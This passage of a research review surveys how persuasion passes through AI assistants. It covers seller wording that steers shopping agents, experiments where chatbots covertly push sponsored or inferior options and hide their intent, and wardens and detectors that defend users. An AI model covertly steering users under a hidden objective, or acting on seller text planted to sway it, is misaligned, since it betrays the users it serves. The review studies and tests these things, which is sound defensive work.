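| "Buyers keep it" instead of "buyers return it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0 |

The last row tests framing most directly. One product page said that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, and the other said, equivalently, that one in ten returns it. GPT-4o would recommend the first at a 22% higher price, while the wording made no difference to Llama-3.3-70B's recommendations. Marking a product as scarce barely helped it with any model, and at equal prices Claude Sonnet chose the scarce product only 19% of the time. GPT-4o also responded more to endorsements from relevant experts. An endorsement from audio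 experts raised the price at which it would recommend a coffee machine by about 2%, while one from suitable experts raised it by about 22%.

A cue can have a high price-equivalent because it is persuasive or because price has little effect on the model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro kept recommending the best seller at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%. Price-equivalents should therefore be compared between models with care.

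Comparisons between experiments need even more. The ACES estimates imply a similar exchange rate, because the model that Allouah and colleagues fitted gives each tag and the logarithm of price a coefficient:

premium = e^(tag coefficient ÷ size of price coefficient) − 1

For the "Overall Pick" tag, this is e^(1.060 ÷ 1.623) − 1, or 92%, for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are several times larger than most of the premiums in the table above. Part of the gap may arise because the tag comes from the platform rather than the seller. The task also differs. A small price difference is an obvious reason to choose between twins, but the eight ACES products differ in brand and features, so models tolerate larger price differences. The value of a cue measured in one shop therefore doesn't carry over to another.

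The percentages are rough even within one experiment. For the 10,000-customer claim, estimates for the six pairs of headphones ranged from 10% to more than 26%, the highest value tested. Rewording the task changed the estimates for some strong cues by up to eight percentage points. Buecheler and colleagues recommend trusting the ranking of cues more than the exact figures.

### Writing pages for assistants

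Generative engine optimisation works only if the assistant's search finds the page and the model then cites or recommends what is on it. The shop experiments test only the second step, because the researchers showed the model every product.

Allouah and colleagues measured how much a seller could gain by rewriting a product's description. They recorded an assistant's choices over 200 trials in each category, picked one product at random, and gave a second model its features, a screenshot of the page and every rival's market share. The second model, which was told not to invent features, rewrote the product's description. Over another 200 trials with the same layouts, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

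Three quarters of the rewrites behind these averages made no statistically significant difference, while the other six gained between 9 and 24 points. A seller who can test several descriptions and keep the best should therefore do better than these single attempts. Buecheler and colleagues did something similar when they scored nine cues on five pairs of headphones, chose the best and tested it again in new trials. Its price-equivalent was 13.3 points higher than the average of the nine (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 17.8). Truthful rewording alone had less effect. Twelve accurate versions of one description had price-equivalents between 2.3% and 8.0%.

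These results suggest that optimisation can work when only one seller does it and that seller can test the model. Buecheler and colleagues also cite evidence from outside mock shops, where crafted page content led commercial search assistants to promote one seller's products and disparage its rivals'. They add that when many sellers do this, recommendation rates can fall for all products, an effect that models of competition can be used to study.

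Sellers may already be writing for assistants. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* describes an analysis by Ethayarajh and Frey of more than six million Etsy listings. They looked for wording that makes it easier to predict which listings an agent will feature. They found strong effects in generic consumer categories, but no statistically significant ones in art and collectibles or in books and music, where buyers may object to the use of AI. The wording was not randomly assigned, so another possible explanation is that sellers use language models to save time and unintentionally produce text that suits other models. Either way, assistants would be reading more text that influences their choices.

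### Summaries and headlines

When assistants summarise rather than buy, researchers check whether the summary keeps the slant of the source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

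The four models were small or old even when the study appeared: GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini had the worst result, changing the tone of 34.5% of product reviews, while the other three changed between 14.5% and 16%. Newer assistants may well do better. Classifier errors would also tend to inflate the count, since a source near the border between neutral and positive can change label without a real change in tone.

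For pass-through, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. Across the four models and both kinds of text, about 63% of the changes were from positive or negative to neutral. The most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which fits the suggestion that summarising unintentionally removes some persuasion from a text. The interview results were less reassuring, because between 7% and 9% of the summaries turned a neutral source negative and so added a slant. Across both kinds of text, 78% of summaries kept the source's overall tone, but a three-way label is too coarse to show whether they also kept a particular claim, such as a flattering battery figure.

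Before summarising, an assistant often has to decide which stories matter, sometimes from their headlines alone. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events. Four recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek-v4-flash and LongCat-2.0, used five-point scales to rate how severe each event was and how misleading each headline was. The main experiment produced 16,591 valid responses.

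A headline with emotional wording and an approximate number raised severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points compared with a plain headline about the same event. A positive version lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points. When the researchers also supplied the article, the severity bias fell by 54% for MiMo-v2.5-pro, 64% for LongCat-2.0, 75% for DeepSeek-v4-flash and 80% for Dots3-note-preview. If those percentages apply to the emotional headlines, the remaining effect was about 0.16 to 0.35 points.

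An assistant that opens each article before ranking it should therefore be less exposed to publishers' framing than one that only skims headlines, although it will cost more to run. All four models rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the plain ones, but still rated the events described in the emotional headlines as more severe. An assistant could therefore correctly flag a headline as misleading and still give the story too much prominence.

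Zhou and Zhang report no confidence intervals for these contrasts, and the emotional headline changed two things at once. People are sensitive to headlines too. In their small comparison with 20 people, a more negative verb made headlines seem 0.76 points more misleading, within the models' range of 0.33 to 1.06.

### Evidence that persuasion techniques fail on assistants

Other researchers report nearly the opposite of the shopping results. Imas (2026) previewed work with Bursztyn and Jabarian in *Human persuasion tricks may not work on AI agents*, writing that most of the techniques firms have spent millions on to attract attention and affect choices do not work on AI agents.

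*Agentic Marketing* (Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian, 2026) appears to report an experiment that the three registered in April 2026. They planned for 200 people to make 20 choices each between two simple lotteries, one strictly better than the other. In half of the choices, the worse lottery would carry one of five marketing techniques: salience, highlighting, preselection, obstruction of information, or "confirmshaming", which words the refusal so that people feel bad about choosing it. AI models would face the same choices. This design has a clear advantage over most of the shop experiments because each choice has a right answer, so choosing the marketed option is an error. But the registration predates the data, and the preview names no models and gives no effect sizes, so this is not yet an established finding.

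In *Research*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, Sabbah and Acar (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a test of eight common promotional mechanisms on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the agents as they influence people. Scarcity cues and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects.

Three differences between the experiments could explain much of the disagreement in their results. One is how much better one option is than the others. If a model can calculate that one lottery is better, a highlighted button gives it no reason to choose the other. The grocery experiment gave models little to calculate, and in ABxLab the added lines had a much larger effect when ratings and prices were equal. An assistant might resist pressure only when it can check the value of an option.

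This cannot be the whole explanation. In the price experiments, GPT-4o recommended headphones that cost 10% more than an identical pair because of a one-sentence claim that experts liked them. Models can also miss a better option without any persuasion. In ACES trials where otherwise identical products differed by 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated one 28.7% of the time.

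The kind of technique probably matters too. Highlighting and shaming give a model no information about the product, and a countdown or stock notice gives it little, while expert recommendations and sales figures are at least presented as evidence. Scarcity had weak effects in ACES, the price experiments and Sabbah and Acar's test. Endorsements had strong effects in ACES and ABxLab, and on several models in the price experiments. If this difference explains the results, assistants would block much of the influence that works through pressure and attention, but pass on claims that sound informative, including false ones. Preselection does not fit this explanation well, because it provides no evidence but had large effects in the grocery.

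The remaining difference is what counts as failure. A technique that attracts some models and repels others is unreliable for a marketer, but it still distorts each assistant's choices. Claude Sonnet, for example, tends to avoid products described as scarce. If an assistant rejects a good product because its page mentions low stock, the user is worse off even if the seller gains nothing.

Researchers could test these explanations by attaching each technique to an option that is worse than the alternative by a known amount, increasing that amount from zero, and using the same current models throughout. If the size of the quality gap matters most, all the techniques should lose their effect at about the same rate as it grows. If the kind of technique matters more, endorsements should still work at gaps where highlighting no longer does.

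### From simulated shops to real users

If an assistant buys without asking, its choice becomes the user's, so the ABxLab results give a rough estimate of how much of a seller's influence reaches the user's purchase. An added line shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 37.2 points and people's by 9.9, a ratio of about 3.8. The ratio is 1.4 for GPT-5, 0.8 for o3 and 0.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The same line would therefore influence a purchase much more if Claude Sonnet 4 made it than if the user did, and hardly at all if Llama 4 Maverick made it.

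These ratios are uncertain because the human effect was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. A true effect half as large, or nearly twice as large, would also fit the data. The estimate also applies only to full delegation. Most people still see a recommendation before they buy, and may reject it, trust it more than they would trust the shop, or use it to start their own search. Measuring these reactions requires experiments with people.

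The imaginary customers also differed from real ones because most prompts gave no details about them, which left the model free to rely on whatever the page offered. A real user might have a budget, a favourite brand and past orders, and the ABxLab follow-up suggests that even one sentence about the user can change which cues affect the model's choice. It is unclear whether a fuller description would protect the user from sellers' influence or give sellers more to appeal to.

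Commercial assistants add their own search systems, hidden instructions and sometimes business arrangements with shops. They also choose from far more than two or eight products. Some of the tested models, especially GPT-4o, are now old. One update reversed a preference for rows, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

The experiments can show that a sentence changed the assistant's choice, and the price test can measure the extra cost to the user if that sentence was worthless. But no customer in these shops received a product, so the experiments cannot show whether the user would have liked the headphones, returned them, or noticed that something had steered the choice.

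## Experiments on people: how much influence reaches the user through an assistant?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how often people who shop through an assistant choose the products it promotes. They ran two preregistered experiments, filing their predictions and methods in advance. The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it.

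### Choosing a book

The software randomly assigned "sponsored" status to one in five of the books that participants saw. Some participants used an ordinary search page, which listed ten books at a time with two unlabelled sponsored ones at the top. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the chatbot's catalogue searches returned five matching books, one of them sponsored.

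In the neutral version, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but kept to the catalogue's descriptions. In the other three versions, the researchers told the model to steer people towards the sponsored book. One of these also had a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers told the model to hide its intent.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing (points) |
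|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored first, neutral | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Same, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

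Because sponsorship was random, people unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. The rate with search was not significantly different from 20%. The rate with the neutral chatbot was 26.8%, which is above chance but not significantly above the rate with search (a difference of 4.4 percentage points, 95% interval −3.9 to 12.7).

Telling the model to persuade had a much larger effect. The persuading chatbot also put the sponsored book first, so placement probably accounts for about 7 of its 41 points above chance. Most of the rest came from what the model wrote. It gave sponsored books 67 more words on average. It also often added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two habits were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice, ahead of any praise for the sponsored book. The models decided when to use them, so this is a correlation.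 It still suggests a risk for ordinary summaries, since an assistant that gives one product a paragraph and another a single line may favour the first without being told to.

Few participants noticed the steering. Those who noticed the persuading chatbot's bias were 80% accurate in naming the books involved.

The labels and warning lowered the rate of sponsored choices by 5.7 points. This was not statistically significant, though the interval includes a fall of up to 15 points. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with a separate group of people. No version combined labels with neutral descriptions, so the experiments do not show whether a relay that keeps a shop's "sponsored" tag protects anyone. They also did not test a warden, whose private warnings would cover the chatbot's conduct as well as the product's status.

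About a third of participants in every version kept their book when the researchers offered $1 instead. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuading chatbot genuinely convinced people. A simpler explanation is that all five books matched the request, so a reader lost little by taking one instead of another. Most participants preferred the dollar, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

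The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. Of the people who had kept their book, about one in six gave it up in the persuading version, one in nine in the neutral chatbot version and one in thirteen in the search version. This may be because people hold a chatbot to a higher standard than a search page, but the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, which could have produced the same difference.

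### Why these results give no pass-through figure

The neutral chatbot is the closest of the five versions to a relaying assistant, so it is tempting to compare it with search. Sponsored placement raised the rate of sponsored choices by 2.4 points in search and 6.8 points with the neutral chatbot:

(26.8 − 20) ÷ (22.4 − 20) = 2.8

The data are too imprecise to show how much of the search page's influence the chatbot passed on. The point estimates imply 280%, but the 95% interval for the search effect runs from −1.7 to 6.5 points. If the chatbot's effect is held at 6.8 points, the ratio of the chatbot's effect to the search effect is about 1 when the true search effect is 6.5 points, about 14 when it is half a point, and negative if placing a book first in search puts people off.

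More participants would narrow the range. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people per version, enough to detect differences of roughly 10 points. They would have needed about 2,200 people in the search version alone to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2.4-point search effect from zero. Detecting a 4.4-point difference between search and the neutral chatbot would take about 1,500 people in each version.

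Even a larger sample would not make this a test of relaying, however, because the chatbot never read the search page. The chatbot and the search page searched the same catalogue and displayed the results in their own ways. The comparison also covers only the order of the books. Books were sponsored at random, which rules out any effect of selection, their descriptions were of the same kind as the rest, and no seller had written text that the chatbot could repeat.

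In the neutral version, position had a fairly small effect on people. It had a much larger effect on the assistants in the ACES marketplace, where moving a product could make Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but if the contrast holds, an assistant that shows the user several options will pass on less of the influence of a shop's product order than one that buys for her.

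### Assistants told to persuade

The other large experiments on people also gave the model a goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health before and after learning more about it. They could also act on their view, in one task by committing money.

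Some participants learned about the topic by talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In one version the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A control group read static information cards instead.

The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that differed between topics and countries. It was not consistently more successful in the versions where it used manipulative techniques more often. A defensive assistant that removes manipulative-looking phrases may therefore not remove a corresponding share of the influence.

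The control group's cards were one-sided too, because the researchers chose them to favour one outcome. The studies therefore compare a slanted source with a slanted conversation. Adding a group that read a neutral assistant's summary of the same cards would have tested whether such an assistant passes on the slant.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers for decisions about money, such as purchases, or about emotional matters, such as resolving a conflict. The adviser they call neutral aimed only to benefit the user. The second had a hidden objective of promoting an inferior option, and the third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics.

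When the adviser had only the hidden objective, the odds that a participant rated the promoted option above the best one were 5.2 times as high as with the neutral adviser in financial decisions, and 5.5 times as high in emotional ones. Odds ratios can sound larger than the change in probability they describe. If 30% of people preferred the inferior option after talking to the neutral adviser, an odds ratio of 5.2 would mean that about 69% did so with the hidden objective, a little more than double. Adding psychological tactics gave ratios of 8.0 and 5.7, but Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the tactics increased the effect overall. The choices were hypothetical and the stakes were low.

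This neutral adviser optimises for the user's benefit, so it is not a relay in the sense used here. It is close to an agent advocate, and the experiment compares it with an assistant working against the user.

A press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026) describes a similar result for investments, where biased AI recommendations led people away from the best option, including some who would have chosen well without advice. An advantage over the book experiments is that one option is better, so following the biased advice is a measurable mistake.

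*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured effects on opinions. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

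The models moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. They moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

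None of these models was relaying a third party's message, but the explanation Hackenburg and colleagues propose is relevant to assistants that do. Across the groups of persuaders, persuasive effect closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. A short digest contains few claims, which suggests that summarizing a third party's message should weaken its influence.

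In one test, the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. This cut its average reply from 294 words to 55 and its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%. This is a rough guide to summaries, which might lose more influence because they cannot answer the reader's objections, or less if they keep the claims that matter most.

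Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other party had lied. If the same is true of digests, users will rarely catch false claims their assistant has copied from a source.

The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation may therefore be weak evidence of how an assistant affects someone who consults it every morning.

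All these experiments show what happens once someone gives an assistant a persuasive goal, as a provider that sells advertising might. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how readily models adopt one. They had 15 models act as customer-service assistants and recorded which of two options each recommended without a goal. Then they added one sentence to the company's instructions telling the model to get the customer to take the other option. Among nine open-weight models, the share of replies that pushed that option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. GPT-6.1-sol pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies.

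A persuading assistant can look neutral to an outside observer. Jiang and colleagues trained software on replies from models with an openly stated goal, then used it to judge whether a given push came from the company's instructions. When the company had instructed the model to hide the goal, the software scored 53% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Training it on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%.

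### The missing experiment on relaying

In one experiment, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The university attributes this to positive framing that the models added.

When Alessa and colleagues had models summarise product reviews, the most common shift in framing was from positive to neutral. The 32% may therefore apply only to summaries that make a review sound better. If the effect held for summaries in general, a relaying assistant could influence a purchase more than the page it relays.

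The result also shows a weakness in the pass-through formula, which counts every change in the user's choices as the third party's influence, although the additional influence here came from the model. An experiment can separate the model's influence from the third party's by varying both the source and the way people read it, but none of the experiments described above varies both.

| Experiment | What people read or heard without the tested AI | What the AI did | Group with no persuasion |
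|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Search page with sponsored books first | Placed books neutrally, or persuaded | None, but the chance rate is known |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided cards | Persuaded | None |
| Sabour and colleagues | Nothing | Advised for the user, or persuaded | The neutral adviser |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Human persuaders | Persuaded | Chat on a neutral topic |
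| UC San Diego | Original review | Summarised | None |

A suitable design would take a seller's page in two versions, one with persuasive wording and one without. Half of the participants would read one of the pages, and the other half would read a neutral assistant's summary of one. Suppose these were the results:

| | Plain page | Persuasive page | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read directly | 30% buy | 40% buy | 10 points |
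| Read through the assistant | 38% buy | 43% buy | 5 points |

Pass-through of the wording is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. The assistant also adds 8 points of its own, even with the plain page. An experiment that used only the persuasive page, with the plain page's 30% as the baseline, would have included those 8 points in pass-through and given a figure of 130%. The same design would work for selection, with the platform's top ten posts and ten random posts in place of the two pages.

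With the numbers in this example, the experiment would need about 2,900 participants in each of the four groups, or nearly 12,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of showing that the assistant had reduced the effect of the wording. That is slightly more than took part in Google DeepMind's nine studies combined. With 400 in each group, as in the book experiments, the margin of error on the reduction would be more than 9 points either way, larger than the 5-point reduction. Having each participant make many choices would lower the number of people needed, and having them use the assistant daily for several weeks would show whether small effects accumulate or users learn to discount them.

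## Trials of defensive assistants and user-side filters

In the book experiments, "Sponsored" labels and a warning had no clear effect on people's choices. Other researchers have tested stronger defences. Some monitor a conversation and warn the user about it, and others rebuild her feed around what she says she wants.

### How a warden works

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a warden that protects someone who is making a decision with an AI adviser. Each turn of the conversation has three steps:

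1. The adviser sends the user a message.
2. The warden reads the conversation so far and either sends the user a private note or stays silent.
3. The user replies to the adviser.

The warden cannot see the adviser's private reasoning, and it cannot block or change a message. It never communicates with the adviser. The user makes the final decision and can ignore every note.

The warden is an ordinary language model with about a page of instructions. Under these instructions, it should step in when it detects clear manipulation tactics (such as false urgency or guilt), suspicious claims, pressure that grows after the user resists, attempts to bypass established procedures, or signs that the adviser is improperly influencing the user. It should stay silent if a request looks routine, the user is coping well, or there are only vague grounds for suspicion. Each note rates the risk as medium or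 high and gives a short warning with one concrete action.

In one conversation about investments, the warden told the user that the adviser kept pushing a particular fund despite her sound calculations, and advised her to stick to them. So a note can contain advice about the decision as well as a warning about the adviser.

### The trial with people

The 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI adviser. They chose which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding agent, whether to pitch a bold or a safe plan to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. For each participant, two of the advisers were honest and two had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the others had none. The advisers with hidden goals ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden ran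 on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Adversarial advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task, 38 in the board pitch and 19 in the hiring task, where the drop was not statistically significant.

The warden also did some harm when advisers were honest, lowering the share of good decisions by 8.6 points compared with having no warden. In the hiring task, it often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated an honest adviser's interest in the highest expected return as possible manipulation, and it encouraged some users' wish to limit their worst possible loss.

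Some of these false positives did little harm. When an honest coding agent asked to read a folder, users with a warden typically offered to upload a particular file or paste in the text instead, so the work could continue. In the board task, people with a warden chose the better plan more often even when the adviser was honest.

The 8.6-point loss is a rough estimate. If half the participants had a warden, each group had about 120 conversations with honest advisers, which gives a margin of error of around 10 points. The true loss could be close to zero or twice as large.

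In an exit survey, participants who had used the warden gave it 3.9 out of 5 for trust, 4.0 for being understandable and 3.8 for reliability. They answered before the researchers explained the experiment, so they did not know which warnings had been mistaken.

### Simulated users and weaker wardens

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 conversations in which a language model played the user, covering 14 scenarios that they released as the benchmark COAX-Bench. In the main set of 9,408 conversations, a warden cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. It also lowered the rate of good decisions when advisers were honest by 14.8 points, a larger loss than in the trial with people.

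A warden did not have to be as capable as the adversary. The adversary succeeded in 13.5% of conversations when the warden was no stronger than the model it protected, and in 10.8% when the warden matched the adversary. Gemma-3-4b, one of the smallest models in the test, had one of the best balances between stopping adversaries and leaving honest advice alone. A model that small could run on users' own computers, so they would not have to send their conversations to another company.

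The adversary's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden explained its suspicions in its notes than when it could only state that there was a risk. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical, without a warden, also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

The simulated users are an imperfect guide to real ones. When the adviser was adversarial, they followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did, and no single model predicted people's decisions well. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people give in.

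### When a warden is worth having

Whether a warden helps overall depends on how many advisers are adversarial. Suppose a user has 1,000 conversations, 100 of them with adversaries. At the rates in the trial with people, the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions, but the user would also make about 77 fewer good decisions in the other 900 conversations.

Let *p* be the share of adversarial conversations. If a bad decision prevented and a good decision lost matter equally, the warden pays when

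35.0 × *p* > 8.6 × (1 − *p*)

This gives a break-even point of 8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6), or about 20%. For the simulated conversations it is 14.8 ÷ (22.3 + 14.8), or about 40%.

The two errors are often not equally harmful. If being led into a bad decision is *r* times as harmful as losing a good one, the threshold in the trial with people becomes 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35.0*r*).

| Cost of a bad decision relative to a lost good one | Break-even share, people | Break-even share, simulation |
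|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 57% |
| Equal | 20% | 40% |
| 5 times | 4.7% | 12% |
| 20 times | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 times | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Giving a stranger's software access to every personal file could easily be 100 times worse than having to paste in some text by hand. A warden would then be worthwhile even if only one request in 400 were malicious. Being talked into a slightly worse laptop might be less harmful than missing a real bargain, and a warden would then be worthwhile only if the user were dealing with an adversary at least about a third of the time. This suggests using wardens for particular kinds of decision rather than all day.

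The thresholds depend on imprecise estimates. With a margin of 10 points on the harm from false positives, the equal-stakes threshold for people could be anywhere from zero to about 35%. The calculation also leaves out the time spent reading the notes, and it assumes that people would respond to them as they did in the trial, where half the advisers were adversarial. If adversaries were rare, most warnings could be false and people might learn to ignore them, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm.

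Reducing false positives would lower the threshold more than catching more adversaries would. Halving the loss with honest advisers would lower the equal-stakes threshold from 20% to 11%, while raising the protection from 35 points to 50 would lower it only to 15%.

### Showing users the tactics

DISARM, an interface for chat windows, marks the manipulative passages in a chatbot's replies, whereas a warden writes its own advice. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested it on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had picked from a short list. The chatbot always had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. 238 participants had DISARM switched on, and the other 250 used an ordinary chat window.

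After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupts with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may be affecting the user and what hidden incentive it may serve. An early version also had a permanent side panel listing every tactic so far, but the 12 people who tried that version found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it.

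Participants rated their agreement with a statement the chatbot promoted, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Agreement rose by 15.3 points in the ordinary window and by 3.3 points, or 78% less, with DISARM. Adjusted for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3).

DISARM users challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages, argued with its claims in 28.4%, and offered no resistance in 40.5%. Much of the protection may therefore have come from users discounting what they read without saying so. Some users may also have reported a smaller change because the notice had told them the chatbot could be manipulative.

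The 78% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because DISARM did not have to detect the tactics. The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan, which a real manipulator would not supply. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to find the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely agreed with those of two researchers, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two researchers agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49.

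The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so its results can't be used to estimate how often DISARM would put people off good advice or to calculate a break-even point. Trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups by the end. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell more among people who had used DISARM.

Smith and colleagues also worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", encouraging people to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot because they feel protected. Sometimes leaving is the better response, but participants had to send at least seven messages.

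### Detecting manipulation from the text alone

Jiang and colleagues worked on detecting manipulation without access to the assistant's instructions or plans, a problem that DISARM avoids. They looked for one kind, in which a company's assistant uses something personal a customer has told it as a reason to take the option the company wants. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommends the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

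Their detectors, two small language models, again learned from replies with an openly stated sales goal. The researchers tested them on new scenarios, other styles of instruction, and replies from GPT and Gemini models absent from the training data. The hardest task was separating exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. The test sets had equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

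| Detector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained, sees only the reply | 79% |
| Trained, also sees the customer's message | 83% |
| Untrained, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% |
| Untrained, smaller models | 52–53% |

The detectors did worse with vulnerable customers, who most needed them. They missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies from open-weight models when the customer had disclosed a vulnerability such as distress or money trouble, compared with 8% to 16% when the customer had said the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because sympathetic replies to a distressed customer also mention her distress, so they share many words with exploitative replies. The detectors also struggled with kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training.

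A detector with 83% accuracy can produce many false positives when exploitation is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 sales replies are exploitative and the detector misjudges 17% of both the exploitative and the other replies. It would correctly flag 83 replies and wrongly flag 153, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. A stricter threshold would make the warnings more reliable but miss more cases. Jiang and colleagues also tested a broader mix that included replies with no sales push. Exploitative pushes made up 9.1% of that mix, and about two-thirds of the flags were correct when averaged over the possible thresholds.

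Untrained models did badly at this task and at labelling tactics for DISARM, yet an untrained warden more than halved the adversaries' success. This may be because a warden is given a whole conversation instead of one reply, and doesn't have to name the tactic or distinguish exploitation from salesmanship. It can also help by detecting that the adviser's recommendation doesn't fit the facts, as it did when it told the investor to trust her calculations.

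If that is the main reason the warden works, the user may benefit more from a second opinion than from a manipulation detector. Wachowiak and colleagues say it is still unclear how much of the effect on people comes from the warden's presence, its alerts or its advice. A trial could test this by giving another group a second adviser that comments on the decision but never mentions manipulation.

### Reordering a feed

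A filter on a feed can change which posts the user is likely to see without having to detect whether anyone is being manipulative. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a field experiment that did this on X. Affective polarization is dislike of people on the other political side.

The researchers' software identified the political posts in a participant's feed and increased or decreased exposure to those expressing any of eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers expected more exposure to raise affective polarization and less exposure to lower it. Participants answered occasional questions inside the feed and completed a survey after ten days. According to the paper's title, the reranking altered their affective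 polarization.

This evidence applies not only to filters but also to assistants that simply relay content, since one that summarises the top of X's feed may pass on some of the effect.

The experiment is weaker evidence that a defensive assistant serves its user, because the researchers chose the filter's goal. Some participants may have welcomed a calmer feed, while others may have wanted to know how angry people were. The same kind of software can also make a feed more hostile, so the choice of goal matters as much as whether the filter works.

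### Feeds built from what users ask for

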